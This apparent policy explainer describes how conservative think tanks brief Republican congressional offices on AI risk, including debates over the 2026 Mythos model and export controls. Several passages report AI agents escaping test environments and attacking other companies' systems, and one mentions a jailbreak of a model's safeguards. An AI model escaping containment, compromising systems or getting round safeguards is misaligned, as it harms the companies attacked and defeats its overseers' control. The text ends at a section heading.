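# How right-of-center think tanks brief Republican offices in Congress on AI risk

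## The organizations, the offices they advise, and how influence can be judged

Republican members of Congress and their staff get much of their outside advice on artificial intelligence from right-of-center think tanks, meaning research and advocacy organizations whose main audience is conservative, libertarian or Republican. The best known are the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the R Street Institute. American Compass and the Abundance Institute are newer. Scholars at all five publish papers, testify at hearings, write to committees and brief congressional staff. They often disagree with one another about AI.

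The think tanks disagree partly over catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or comparable harm, either because someone misuses it or because a system escapes human control. That debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The think tanks also disagree over who should write the rules. In *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson and Smith (2025) of the Abundance Institute counted more than 700 AI bills under consideration in state legislatures at the end of February 2025. Congress could respond with preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, or with a moratorium, a time-limited ban on making or enforcing certain laws. House Republicans tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. China comes up in nearly all of these arguments,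 and with it export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad, here chiefly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

Brad Littlejohn, who works on AI at American Compass, says conservative AI policy barely existed until recently. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he counts "at least a couple dozen of us" in the field now.

### The main organizations

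AEI, the oldest of the five, was founded in 1938 to spread knowledge of the advantages of free enterprise, according to HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*. Heritage dates from 1973, and its mission statement in Charity Navigator's *The Heritage Foundation* lists free enterprise, limited government, traditional values and a strong national defense. Former employees of the Heartland Institute started R Street in 2012. R Street has more than 70 staff and accepts no government funding, according to its *About R Street* page, and its recruitment page, *Employment*, describes it as center-right.

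The Abundance Institute is much smaller. Chris Koopman, its founder and chief executive, previously helped launch a research center at Utah State University, and the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of 12 that wants to remove obstacles to new technologies. Neil Chilson leads its AI work. He was once acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. Oren Cass, a former adviser to Mitt Romney, founded American Compass at the start of 2020, according to his website. American Compass rejects "growth for its own sake" as a goal in favor of family, community and industry, according to its *Our Mission*.

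| Organization | Founded | Outlook | Main AI staff | Institutional positions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | 1973 | Conservative, with weight on family and traditional values | Bret Swanson | Yes, one for all staff |
| AEI | 1938 | Free enterprise | Will Rinehart, Shane Tews, James Pethokoukis and others | No, each scholar speaks alone |
| R Street Institute | 2012 | Free markets, "limited, effective government" | Adam Thierer | Shared mission; scholars testify in their own names |
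| Abundance Institute | After 2018 | Optimistic about technology, wary of rules | Neil Chilson | Its 2025 White House filing gives the authors' views only |
| American Compass | 2020 | Economic populism centered on family and industry | Brad Littlejohn, Chris Griswold | Shared mission; outside advisers keep posts elsewhere |

The last column affects how a congressional office should read a paper. Heritage employees may argue in private, but in public they advocate "a single, unified position," a rule that the Heritage Foundation's *Why We Speak with One Voice* presents as a strategic advantage over bodies whose experts contradict each other. Heritage's policy, communications, government relations and grassroots teams all promote that position. AEI takes no institutional positions on any issue, according to a footnote in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart's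 (2026) written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. AEI's spokesperson, Keller (2023), wrote that its scholars are free to disagree with management and with each other. A staffer can therefore attribute a Heritage paper's position to Heritage, but would be wrong to report that "AEI supports preemption" even if several AEI scholars do, because each AEI paper represents only its author's view. The Abundance Institute attaches a similar disclaimer to Chilson and Smith's filing, but it probably means less there, since a group of 12 with one head of AI policy has little room for a rival view.

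Heritage's single position can still change with its staff. Kara Frederick directed its technology policy center when CSIS interviewed her, Chilson and R Street's Brandon Pugh for *AI Policy in Trump 2.0*, a podcast about the incoming administration. In June 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) named Swanson director of its Center for Technology and the Human Person. Swanson had spent ten years at AEI and co-founded its technology research program. AEI has many people writing about technology. An April 2025 listing on its website shows work by seven technology authors in little over a week, on subjects from satellite broadband to role-playing chatbots.

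Five other organizations appear often in the same debates:

- The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) works on frontier AI, robotics, surveillance and data centers. Sam Hammond directs its AI policy, as Drayson, in *Updates from the AI Team*, notes.
- The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) dates from 2021, when, according to Ballotpedia's *America First Policy Institute*, Brooke Rollins, Larry Kudlow and Linda McMahon founded it. Michael Faulkender now chairs the AI work of the America First Policy Institute.
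- The Cato Institute is libertarian and wants light regulation of AI.
- The Hudson Institute specializes in defense and foreign policy, so its interest in AI runs mostly through China.
- The Institute for Family Studies researches marriage and child-rearing, and approaches AI through its effects on children and families.

These organizations can be sorted into free-market groups, which mainly want light regulation (R Street, the Abundance Institute, Cato), and populist and social-conservative groups, which mainly distrust large technology firms or want to protect families and workers (American Compass, the Institute for Family Studies). Heritage belongs partly to both, and AEI, which has no common position, fits neither neatly. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, divides conservatives into three camps and calls the most cautious the Skeptics. They come mostly from the religious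 and populist right, fear lost jobs, concentrated power and harm to children, and favor measures such as limits on minors' access to chatbots. Nicastro names Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as a leading voice among them. Hawley gave the opening remarks at American Compass's gala in June 2026.

Conservative organizations on the populist side have also formed a coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026 to press for stronger child-safety and AI laws, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Littlejohn chairs its policy council, and Fox News lists Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies among the members. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), however, classes the Alliance as an ally of the venture capitalists who want one federal law to preempt the states. That is hard to reconcile with the founding announcement, the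 Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), which attacks politicians who side with "Big Tech over families." A group's own publications are a better guide to its position than the faction an observer assigns it to.

### A think tank and its lobbying arm

Two Heritage organizations matter to Congress. The Heritage Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In 2010 it launched Heritage Action for America, a separate 501(c)(4) organization, to promote the Foundation's agenda, according to Ballotpedia's *Heritage Action for America*. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains that a charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns, while a 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without limit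 and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity.

A charity can choose to have its lobbying limit set by a formula, which the IRS describes in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The charity may spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission each year and 15 percent of the next $500,000, so a charity with $1 million in such spending could spend $175,000 on lobbying. The limit never exceeds $1 million, however large the charity. Much of what think tanks do for Congress does not count toward this limit, because tax law does not treat nonpartisan analysis as lobbying, nor technical advice that a committee has requested in writing.

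Heritage Action tells supporters that its status lets it back specific legislation and that gifts to it, unlike gifts to the Foundation, are not tax-deductible. It scores members of Congress on their votes and gives activists lists of "target members" to contact. In 2022 it set up a super PAC, the Sentinel Action Fund. The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrasts all this with AEI, which once held back its recommendations until several days after a vote to avoid affecting the outcome.

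Heritage Action spent $250,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $20,000 the quarter before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Action Bumps Up Lobby Budget as New Leader Takes Over* (2026). Its new leader, Steve Chartan, was once chief of staff to Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. The total covers every subject Heritage Action lobbies on, so it does not show how much went to AI. Heritage's two-part structure also makes influence harder to judge, because a member who votes with a Heritage paper may have found it convincing or may have wanted to protect their Heritage Action score.

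### How a Republican office takes in advice

A House member's personal office may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, some of whom work in the home district. The legislative assistant who handles AI usually covers several other subjects too, perhaps telecommunications, health care and agriculture, and seldom has a technical background. The assistant has an hour to prepare the member for a vote and wants a short explanation from someone the member's voters and colleagues would trust. A think tank that shares the member's politics can provide one by phone. Senate offices are larger, but the work is much the same.

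Committee staff are specialists who write the background memo before a hearing, draft bills with help from Congress's own lawyers, and negotiate amendments. A committee's chair decides which hearings it holds and which bills it takes up. The majority party picks most of the witnesses, and the minority commonly picks one of four. Republicans hold the chairs in both chambers until Democrats take control in January 2027.

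Congress has no standing committee on AI, so the subject scatters across older jurisdictions. Adam Thierer's appearances for R Street give an idea of the spread. In March 2024 Thierer read a *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024) to a House Oversight subcommittee at a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI." In April 2025 Thierer (2025) spoke to a House Science subcommittee about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard Thierer's testimony on AI regulation the next month, and in September Thierer (2025) went before a House Judiciary subcommittee whose hearing asked whether the country wanted "a nationwide strategy or Californication." The committees with the most say are these:

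| Committee | What it controls |
|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce | Consumer protection, communications and interstate commerce; the usual route for a bill preempting state AI laws |
| House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Export controls |
| House Science | Federal research and technical standards, including the government's center for testing AI models |
| House and Senate Judiciary | Courts, copyright and legal liability |
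| House Oversight | Investigations of federal agencies, and the government's own use of technology |
| House and Senate Armed Services | Military AI, and the annual defense bill, to which members often attach other measures |
| House and Senate Appropriations | Money, and written instructions to agencies on how to spend it |
| House select committee on China | Investigations and recommendations; it cannot send bills to the floor |

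Advisers shape their material to fit these boundaries. Rinehart's testimony to Senate Banking is mostly about AI and productivity. It also includes an appendix on the economics of computing power, because the committee oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Yusuf Mahmood, then at AFPI, brought a narrower complaint to the China committee in April 2026, telling members that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts with American AI companies, query the models in bulk, and train their own systems on the answers.

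### Six stages of reach

An argument can pass through six stages between a think tank and the statute book:

1. Published: scholars put it out in a paper, article or speech.
2. Submitted to a committee: they send it in as a letter or written comment.
3. Presented by invitation: a committee asks one of them to testify.
4. Matched in bill text: a bill or draft contains the same proposal.
5. Voted on: a committee or a full chamber votes on that text.
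6. Enacted: it becomes law.

An argument can skip stages. An idea can move from a published paper straight into a draft through a private phone call that no outsider sees. The first three stages record interactions between the think tank and the committee. From the fourth stage on, the record shows only that a text agrees with an argument.

Drayson's account of FAI's recent work makes three claims that look alike but differ considerably in strength. Drayson writes that the House Appropriations Committee "picked up" a recommendation by FAI's Daniel King that the Labor Department give priority to training for the trades that build data centers. This is a causal claim, though it concerns a committee report, which guides an agency but lacks the force of a statute. King also gave technical assistance on a bill against the theft of American AI models, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted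 unanimously to advance. He worked on the text, but the members might have voted for it anyway. Finally, Drayson says only that a draft AI bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was "in line with" King's advice in asking for $100 million for the federal AI testing center, not that his advice led to the request.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Suppose R Street publishes a proposal in May and a Republican member introduces the same proposal in June. The simplest explanation may be that both believe in small government. A member who has opposed regulation for twenty years does not need a paper to oppose AI regulation, and may cite one only because it is useful in debate.

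AI companies also fund campaigns to influence policy. In October 2025, Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that a new group, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. Free-market think tanks wanted the same thing, so a preemption bill could result from the advertisements, the think tanks' papers, both or neither. On the other side, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* on a campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. A Republican who starts to favor safeguards may be responding to that campaign rather than to American Compass.

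The White House's influence is even harder to separate from that of the think tanks, because ideas travel between them in both directions. When AFPI opened its AI team, its first chair, the former congressman Chris Stewart, said the team's approach took inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). Five months later the administration published a framework for AI legislation, and *National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance* (Mahmood, 2026) praised it for including "America First recommendations." AFPI may have persuaded the White House, or it may equally have recognized ideas it had first taken from the White House. Republicans in Congress also follow the president directly, and his executive orders include one from December 2025 on a national policy framework for AI, aimed at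 state laws (*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*).

Events can influence think tanks and congressional offices at the same time. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 led to essays from Thierer and a House hearing within months. According to an AFPI research report, experimental AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments between April and August 2026 and attacked the systems of at least ten other companies. An office that began to worry about loss of control that autumn could have picked up the concern from the news rather than from a think tank.

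Even an invitation to testify is ambiguous evidence of influence, since chairs tend to invite people who already agree with them. According to the R Street Institute's own account of the May 2025 Energy and Commerce hearing, the committee's memo had framed the event around European regulation and the "patchwork" of state laws. Thierer then warned of a squeeze between European and state rules. His testimony may have sharpened the committee's case or supplied examples, but the committee had chosen the theme before he spoke.

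A think tank can influence policy without being cited. Chilson and Smith's filing for the White House's AI Action Plan permits the government to reuse its contents without attribution, and congressional drafters rarely credit anyone.

Some kinds of evidence make it easier to judge whether a think tank's paper influenced a bill. The paper should predate the draft bill, and the case for influence is stronger if the two share an unusual mechanism or phrase. Dozens of groups could have suggested "preempt state laws", but few would invent the same exception to it. A record of contact with the drafters also helps. The best evidence is a statement from a member or staffer about what changed their mind, particularly if they had held the opposite view, though few people in Congress have much reason to say so in public.

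## Published positions on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from AI became harder for right-of-center think tanks to treat as speculation in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Two months later the Trump administration briefly barred foreigners from using Mythos and a sister model. Heritage's Bret Swanson and scholars at AEI, R Street, the Abundance Institute and FAI commented on one or both events, so their views can be compared.

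### Mythos and the June restriction

Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies through Project Glasswing so they could fix the weaknesses it found before anyone exploited them. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). The Federal Reserve chair and the Treasury secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting about financial stability. Lawfare reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

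President Trump chose a milder approach in an executive order of June 2, which set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and invited developers to give the government early access for up to 30 days. The order also ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a public model with strict safeguards. It gave a few trusted organizations Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

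On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own employees, after officials learned of a "jailbreak," a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) says the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The department lifted the order on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign of volatile policy.

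This episode reveals more about attitudes to misuse than to loss of control. Mythos raised the danger of hacking, and a scholar could take that seriously and still regard runaway AI as science fiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the two dangers separately on June 10, when he called for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A better test of views on loss of control came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes that escape as the most prominent in a series of incidents.

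### Heritage: a middle way, then a sharper line

Heritage's fullest statement came out on June 23, while the restriction was still in force. It is a Backgrounder, Heritage's name for one of its longer policy papers, by Bret Swanson and Jay Richards, a Heritage vice president. Swanson and Richards (2026), in *Technology and the Human Person*, set out to describe the policy landscape rather than to recommend a bill, and AI safety is one of eleven themes. They think opinion about AI does not follow the usual left-right line, so they sort it along several axes, with a recommended position for each:

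| Axis | One extreme | The other extreme | Recommended position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | "Deflationists" think progress is incremental and overhyped | "Inflationists" think it is revolutionary | "Prudent inflationism": expect transformation, avoid hype |
| Value | Transhumanists want technology to deliver immortality | Neo-Luddites think new technology is almost entirely harmful | Neither; technology should serve human dignity |
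| Safety | Effective altruists fear existential harm and want aggressive intervention | Accelerationists think the benefits vastly outweigh the risks | No global controls and no "reckless dismissal of concerns"; "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members have worked on AI risk for years. Swanson and Richards call its members "secular doomers" who fear killer robots, self-replicating AI and superintelligence, and want governments and the United Nations to intervene.

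The safety row combines the question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe with the question of who should prevent it. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely but wants only American agencies to deal with it would not fit anywhere in the table. Swanson and Richards say that some people want global governance through an alliance with Communist China, but their footnote cites a United Nations advisory report, which is weak evidence about effective altruists. Their claim that safety worries "nearly ground AI to a halt" under President Biden is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during his administration.

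In Swanson and Richards's recommendation, "U.S.-sovereign" rules out an international regulator, but "balanced" rules out very little. They name no agency, test, capability threshold or penalty, so their phrase would fit both the voluntary testing of June 2 and mandatory licensing by the Commerce Department. They do give offices some guidance on what to oppose. They think calls to "pause" AI conflict with the need to stay ahead of America's adversaries, and they warn against acting before asking questions. But a staffer could not tell from this how to vote on a testing requirement.

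The staffer would not learn what Heritage thought of the restriction either. Swanson and Richards mention Mythos once, at the end of a passage on Anthropic's contract dispute with the Department of War, where they note that the White House wanted to give federal agencies access to it. Their footnotes cite web pages they consulted as late as June 17, five days after the Commerce Department acted, though a paper's text is often finished before its notes.

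The first page has a disclaimer that nothing in the paper should be read as "necessarily reflecting the views of The Heritage Foundation" or as an attempt to help or hinder a bill. This is in tension with Heritage's rule that its staff advocate one position in public. The mention of bills suggests a legal purpose, because a charity has to limit its lobbying. Since a center director and a vice president wrote the paper, other Heritage staff will probably follow it, but an office quoting it should still credit Swanson and Richards.

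Five weeks later Swanson wrote a blunter piece alone, *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (2026). Altman, of OpenAI, and Huang, of the chipmaker Nvidia, were visiting after two Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, had come close to the best American ones. Swanson concluded that the Chinese models should jolt Americans out of "fashionable AI fears." He argued that safety advocates overestimate the harm AI can do and underestimate its benefits. He described the "ultimate threat" as a centralized partnership between government and the largest AI firms "under the guise of safety." He also considered the June restriction misguided and complained that the White House had bypassed its own executive order to impose it.

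In their June Backgrounder, Swanson and Richards attributed the idea that people can "combat dangerous AI with good AI" to the accelerationists, one of the two extremes they rejected. In a July column, Swanson made that argument himself, writing that "good AI can counter bad AI." The two pieces agree on much else. Both oppose a rush to regulate and an international regulator, and both take harm to children seriously. The difference may be due to Richards's absence, the opinion column format (it first ran in RealClear Markets) or a month of news. An office that read only the Backgrounder would place Swanson, Heritage's technology director, midway between the two camps, while one that read only the column would place him close to the accelerationists.

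### The regulatory-capture argument

Swanson suspects that Anthropic and the AI safety community may be getting regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the established firms it was meant to restrain. In this scenario, a large AI company warns that its products are dangerous, and the government responds with tests or licenses that the company can afford but its smaller rivals cannot. Open models fare worst, because their developers cannot control what users do with them after download. Eventually only one or two firms remain, and they depend on the government's goodwill. Swanson fears that such firms would help officials censor and propagandize, as he believes the social media companies did.

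In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, AEI's Daniel Lyons (2026) argues that licensing burdens startups most because a license costs money before a product earns any. He adds that licensing pushes the surviving firms toward standardized products, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. Lyons notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He does not doubt that Altman's safety concerns are sincere, but argues that such a scheme would protect OpenAI from competition whatever Altman's reasons.

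Safety advocates dispute who the rules would cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, notes in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (2026) that opponents of regulation have repeatedly warned of harm to "little tech" from laws that apply only to the very largest developers. A startup that trains no frontier model would have nothing to comply with. This answers much of Lyons's point about cost but less of Swanson's point about open models, because some open models are now at or near the frontier, and a threshold high enough to spare small firms could still cover Nvidia or a well-funded newcomer.

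Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to China, which requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, so advance review has not left China with one or two developers. The comparison is rough, because Chinese reviewers also police political content and the number of models is weak evidence of how many startups gave up.

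The June restriction is mixed evidence of regulatory capture. The Commerce Department's order took away Anthropic's best product, which suggests that any attempt by the company to capture its regulator had failed. A Chinese competitor, Z.ai, released an open model the next day and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. The settlement fits Swanson's fears better. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, an informal arrangement between one leading firm and the officials who had just restricted it. Outside the right, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warned that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies.

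The regulatory capture argument is a good reason to examine closely how a rule is designed. But Anthropic could profit from a licensing law and still be right that Mythos can break into a bank, so the argument isn't evidence of how dangerous the models are.

### Whether good AI can counter bad AI

Swanson cites two pieces of evidence for this claim. Models that people call cybersecurity threats have already found and helped patch thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. And when OpenAI's model "broke containment" in July, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, Z.ai's open model, to repel it.

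The patching is real, but it depended on Anthropic restricting access to Mythos, which let defenders use the model through Project Glasswing while attackers could not. Had Anthropic released it to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have received it on the same day. Swanson could answer that a head start is short anyway, since Chinese open models may nearly have matched Fable's hacking abilities within about a month. That is a fair argument against relying on restriction for long, but it also means defenders have only weeks to repair software that many organizations take months to update. The Stimson Center draws a different lesson from the same facts and wants more money and attention for fixing the underlying weaknesses in computer systems.

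The evidence from the Hugging Face case is more mixed than Swanson acknowledges. An open model helped the defenders, which supports keeping open models available. But "good AI" limited the damage only after OpenAI's containment had failed and its models had escaped a test and compromised part of another company's systems.

Safety researchers have a deeper objection, which is that developers may not know how to build the good AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* as saying that Anthropic does not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." If he is right, a defender cannot count on having a trustworthy system as strong as the one that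 has gone wrong, because building one is still an unsolved problem. Swanson's examples also come from hacking, where a defender can patch a hole in hours, whereas a vaccine against a biological threat takes far longer to make and distribute.

### R Street and the Abundance Institute: correct harms as they appear

Well before Mythos, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), which discusses autonomous weapons, superintelligence and "killer robots" and calls for continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. R Street's summary of the study says that treaties, sanctions and other agreements can help with some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. Thierer does not deny the dangers, but he opposes a worldwide AI regulator, which he considers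 unwise and unlikely to work. He also opposes bans and pauses, which he thinks are largely futile because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries may be pressing ahead.

A year later Thierer was more dismissive of the people raising the alarm. He wrote a primer, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley 2024), with communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which published it. The primer catalogues what they regard as extreme rhetoric about AI and defines a "technopanic" as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. It is the nearest thing to a direct Abundance Institute text on existential risk, but it is mostly about how people talk. That earlier technologies also set off alarms is a reason to check a new alarm carefully, but it doesn't show that this one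 is false.

Thierer's general rule in the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* is that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. Thierer calls this "permissionless innovation." The argument for it is that nobody can predict which uses of a general technology will turn out harmful, so a rule written in advance will miss some real harms and block many harmless uses, while a legislature or court that waits can see what went wrong.

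The rule works best when harm comes gradually, shows its cause and can be undone, and critics doubt AI will meet those conditions. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock reply to Thierer and other libertarians that people routinely misjudge exponential growth until it is too late to respond well. In early 2020, they note, some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 because it was less common than the flu. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. A legislature could lose its chance to act on AI while it is still gathering evidence.

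Mythos also bears on Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that the loudest opponents of regulation never expected models to become this powerful, and that their whole argument collapsed with Mythos. That overstates the case against Thierer, whose rule always allowed exceptions for demonstrated dangers. But a model that can break into banks looks like the kind of threat the exception was written for, so the dispute would then be about what a properly targeted law should contain.

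Thierer's response in June focused on the government, though he first faulted Anthropic on X for having "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington." He then called the Commerce Department's order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI" and of central control over computing. His complaint about process is persuasive, since the department issued the order without a published standard or a hearing, but it doesn't address what officials should do when they learn that a model's safeguards have failed.

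Chilson, at the Abundance Institute, was more accommodating toward the June 2 executive order, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces at length. He approved of the order's rejection of mandatory licensing and thought the shorter preview, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft, gave developers more certainty. He was uneasy that the government had no firm deadline for deciding which models the order covers or for choosing which partners could have a model after the preview. Officials could use those gaps to pick winners and losers, or to put short-term security ahead of economic growth and longer-term security. Still, he thought the order might improve on the existing informal system, which was already open to arbitrary use, and said Congress is ultimately responsible for the rules. Chilson can accept government previews of powerful models if the terms are clear, so his position is narrower than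 a general preference for leaving AI alone.

### AEI: agreement against licensing, for different reasons

Lyons wrote on May 8, while Hassett's FDA idea was under discussion. He grants that Mythos's abilities could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. His objection, which he credits to his colleague Bronwyn Howell, is based on the difference between risk and uncertainty. He argues that researchers can estimate a drug's dangers because its chemistry is fixed and the dangers are bounded, but a language model receives a nearly infinite range of requests, and its developers cannot list in advance what might go wrong. They have not eliminated "hallucinations," false statements that a model presents as fact. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security."

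Instead, Lyons would rely on developers' interests and on lawsuits. Anthropic itself found the problem with Mythos, withheld the model and organized Project Glasswing without a government mandate. When companies are less careful, courts can make them pay damages, and the results of many cases will show which design choices cause injury. Lyons admits this is slower and messier than licensing.

Lyons's best example slightly weakens his argument, because Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do by testing it before release. The tests measured one dangerous ability and did not prove the model safe in general, but they were enough to justify holding it back. A government test could aim for the same thing. The uncertainty Lyons describes is also a problem for lawsuits. A company cannot sensibly insure against a harm nobody can foresee, and a court cannot collect more in damages than the company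 owns, which matters if the harm is a failed banking system or an epidemic.

Voluntary restraint also varies by company. A few weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos, David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. If Sacks was right, two companies with similar models made opposite choices. No disaster on the scale Anthropic feared followed, which is some evidence for the optimists, though it covers only one model over a few months.

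Lyons and the safety researchers do share a doubt about the FDA comparison, though for different reasons. Lyons thinks a check before release would require too much of the government. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks it would come too late. She points out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that staff can misuse a model inside the company, or leak it to adversaries, before any release. She favors regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter.

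Will Rinehart, another AEI scholar, objects mainly to how the government uses its power. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), he argues that Mythos ended a period in which companies trained, tested and freely released their models. He says an "ad hoc licensing regime" has replaced it without a law establishing one. Companies remain legally free, but in practice they must meet secret standards that officials enforce at their own discretion. He also says the Commerce Department strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. Rinehart is describing what can happen even without the formal licensing law that Lyons fears. A Republican office could conclude from Lyons that Congress should pass nothing, and from Rinehart that inaction by Congress leaves the matter to the executive branch.

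### FAI: the danger is real, so who should test?

FAI accepted that Mythos was dangerous within two weeks of the announcement. Its April 19 commentary acknowledges that some people doubt the danger, but cites the response of the government and the companies in Project Glasswing as evidence for it. It notes that banks and technology firms that could judge the model for themselves took the threat seriously. The commentary's title rejects laissez-faire but calls for a light touch, which sets FAI somewhat apart from the free-market groups.

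People at FAI disagree about remedies. According to Mowshowitz, Hammond welcomed the June 2 order and worried less than others that it would lead to licensing. But Hammond wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's civilian testing center, to run the reviews instead of the National Security Agency (NSA), because foreign customers might not trust an American model that had passed a spy agency's review. Hammond suggested that the NSA could still build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it.

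Dean Ball, Hammond's colleague and a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the same order a mistake. He thought it contained the infrastructure for a licensing regime, and he objected to classified thresholds because researchers without security clearances would not know whether the order covered the model they were building. He also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

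Ball accepts that misusing AI is dangerous. In May, he and a co-author who had guided AI policy under a Democratic president wrote in The New York Times that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency (Ball 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*). He is more skeptical that AI could cause human extinction. In *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, the blogger alont calls Ball one of the more thoughtful writers on AI policy but thinks he is seriously wrong about whether a misaligned superintelligence could threaten humanity.

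Ball found the June 12 restriction "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China. In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asks readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company releases a powerful medicine, some patients end up in the hospital, and the government, which has just promised never to license drugs, bans this one indefinitely. The real FDA, by contrast, has to give reasons in writing and allow appeals. Ball wants Congress to write rules that bind the government as well as the companies, though he does not want an FDA for AI.

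Ball's proposal borrows from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Elected officials would decide how much catastrophic risk the public should tolerate. Competing private bodies, supervised by the government, would then make the technical judgments, such as how serious a particular jailbreak is. Ball thinks White House officials judged the Fable jailbreak badly because they had little time, little technical background and a grudge against Anthropic. The weak point in his plan is the competition, because developers would have reason to hire the most lenient inspector. The supervising agency would need the skill to notice this, which is scarce in government, and the power to remove that inspector.

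Ball and Mowshowitz are unlikely allies in wanting Congress to replace the June 2 order with a statute. Mowshowitz considers the order a licensing system in effect, and he supported it only because he thought the alternative was nothing.

### AFPI and the populist right: loss of control as a reason to distrust companies

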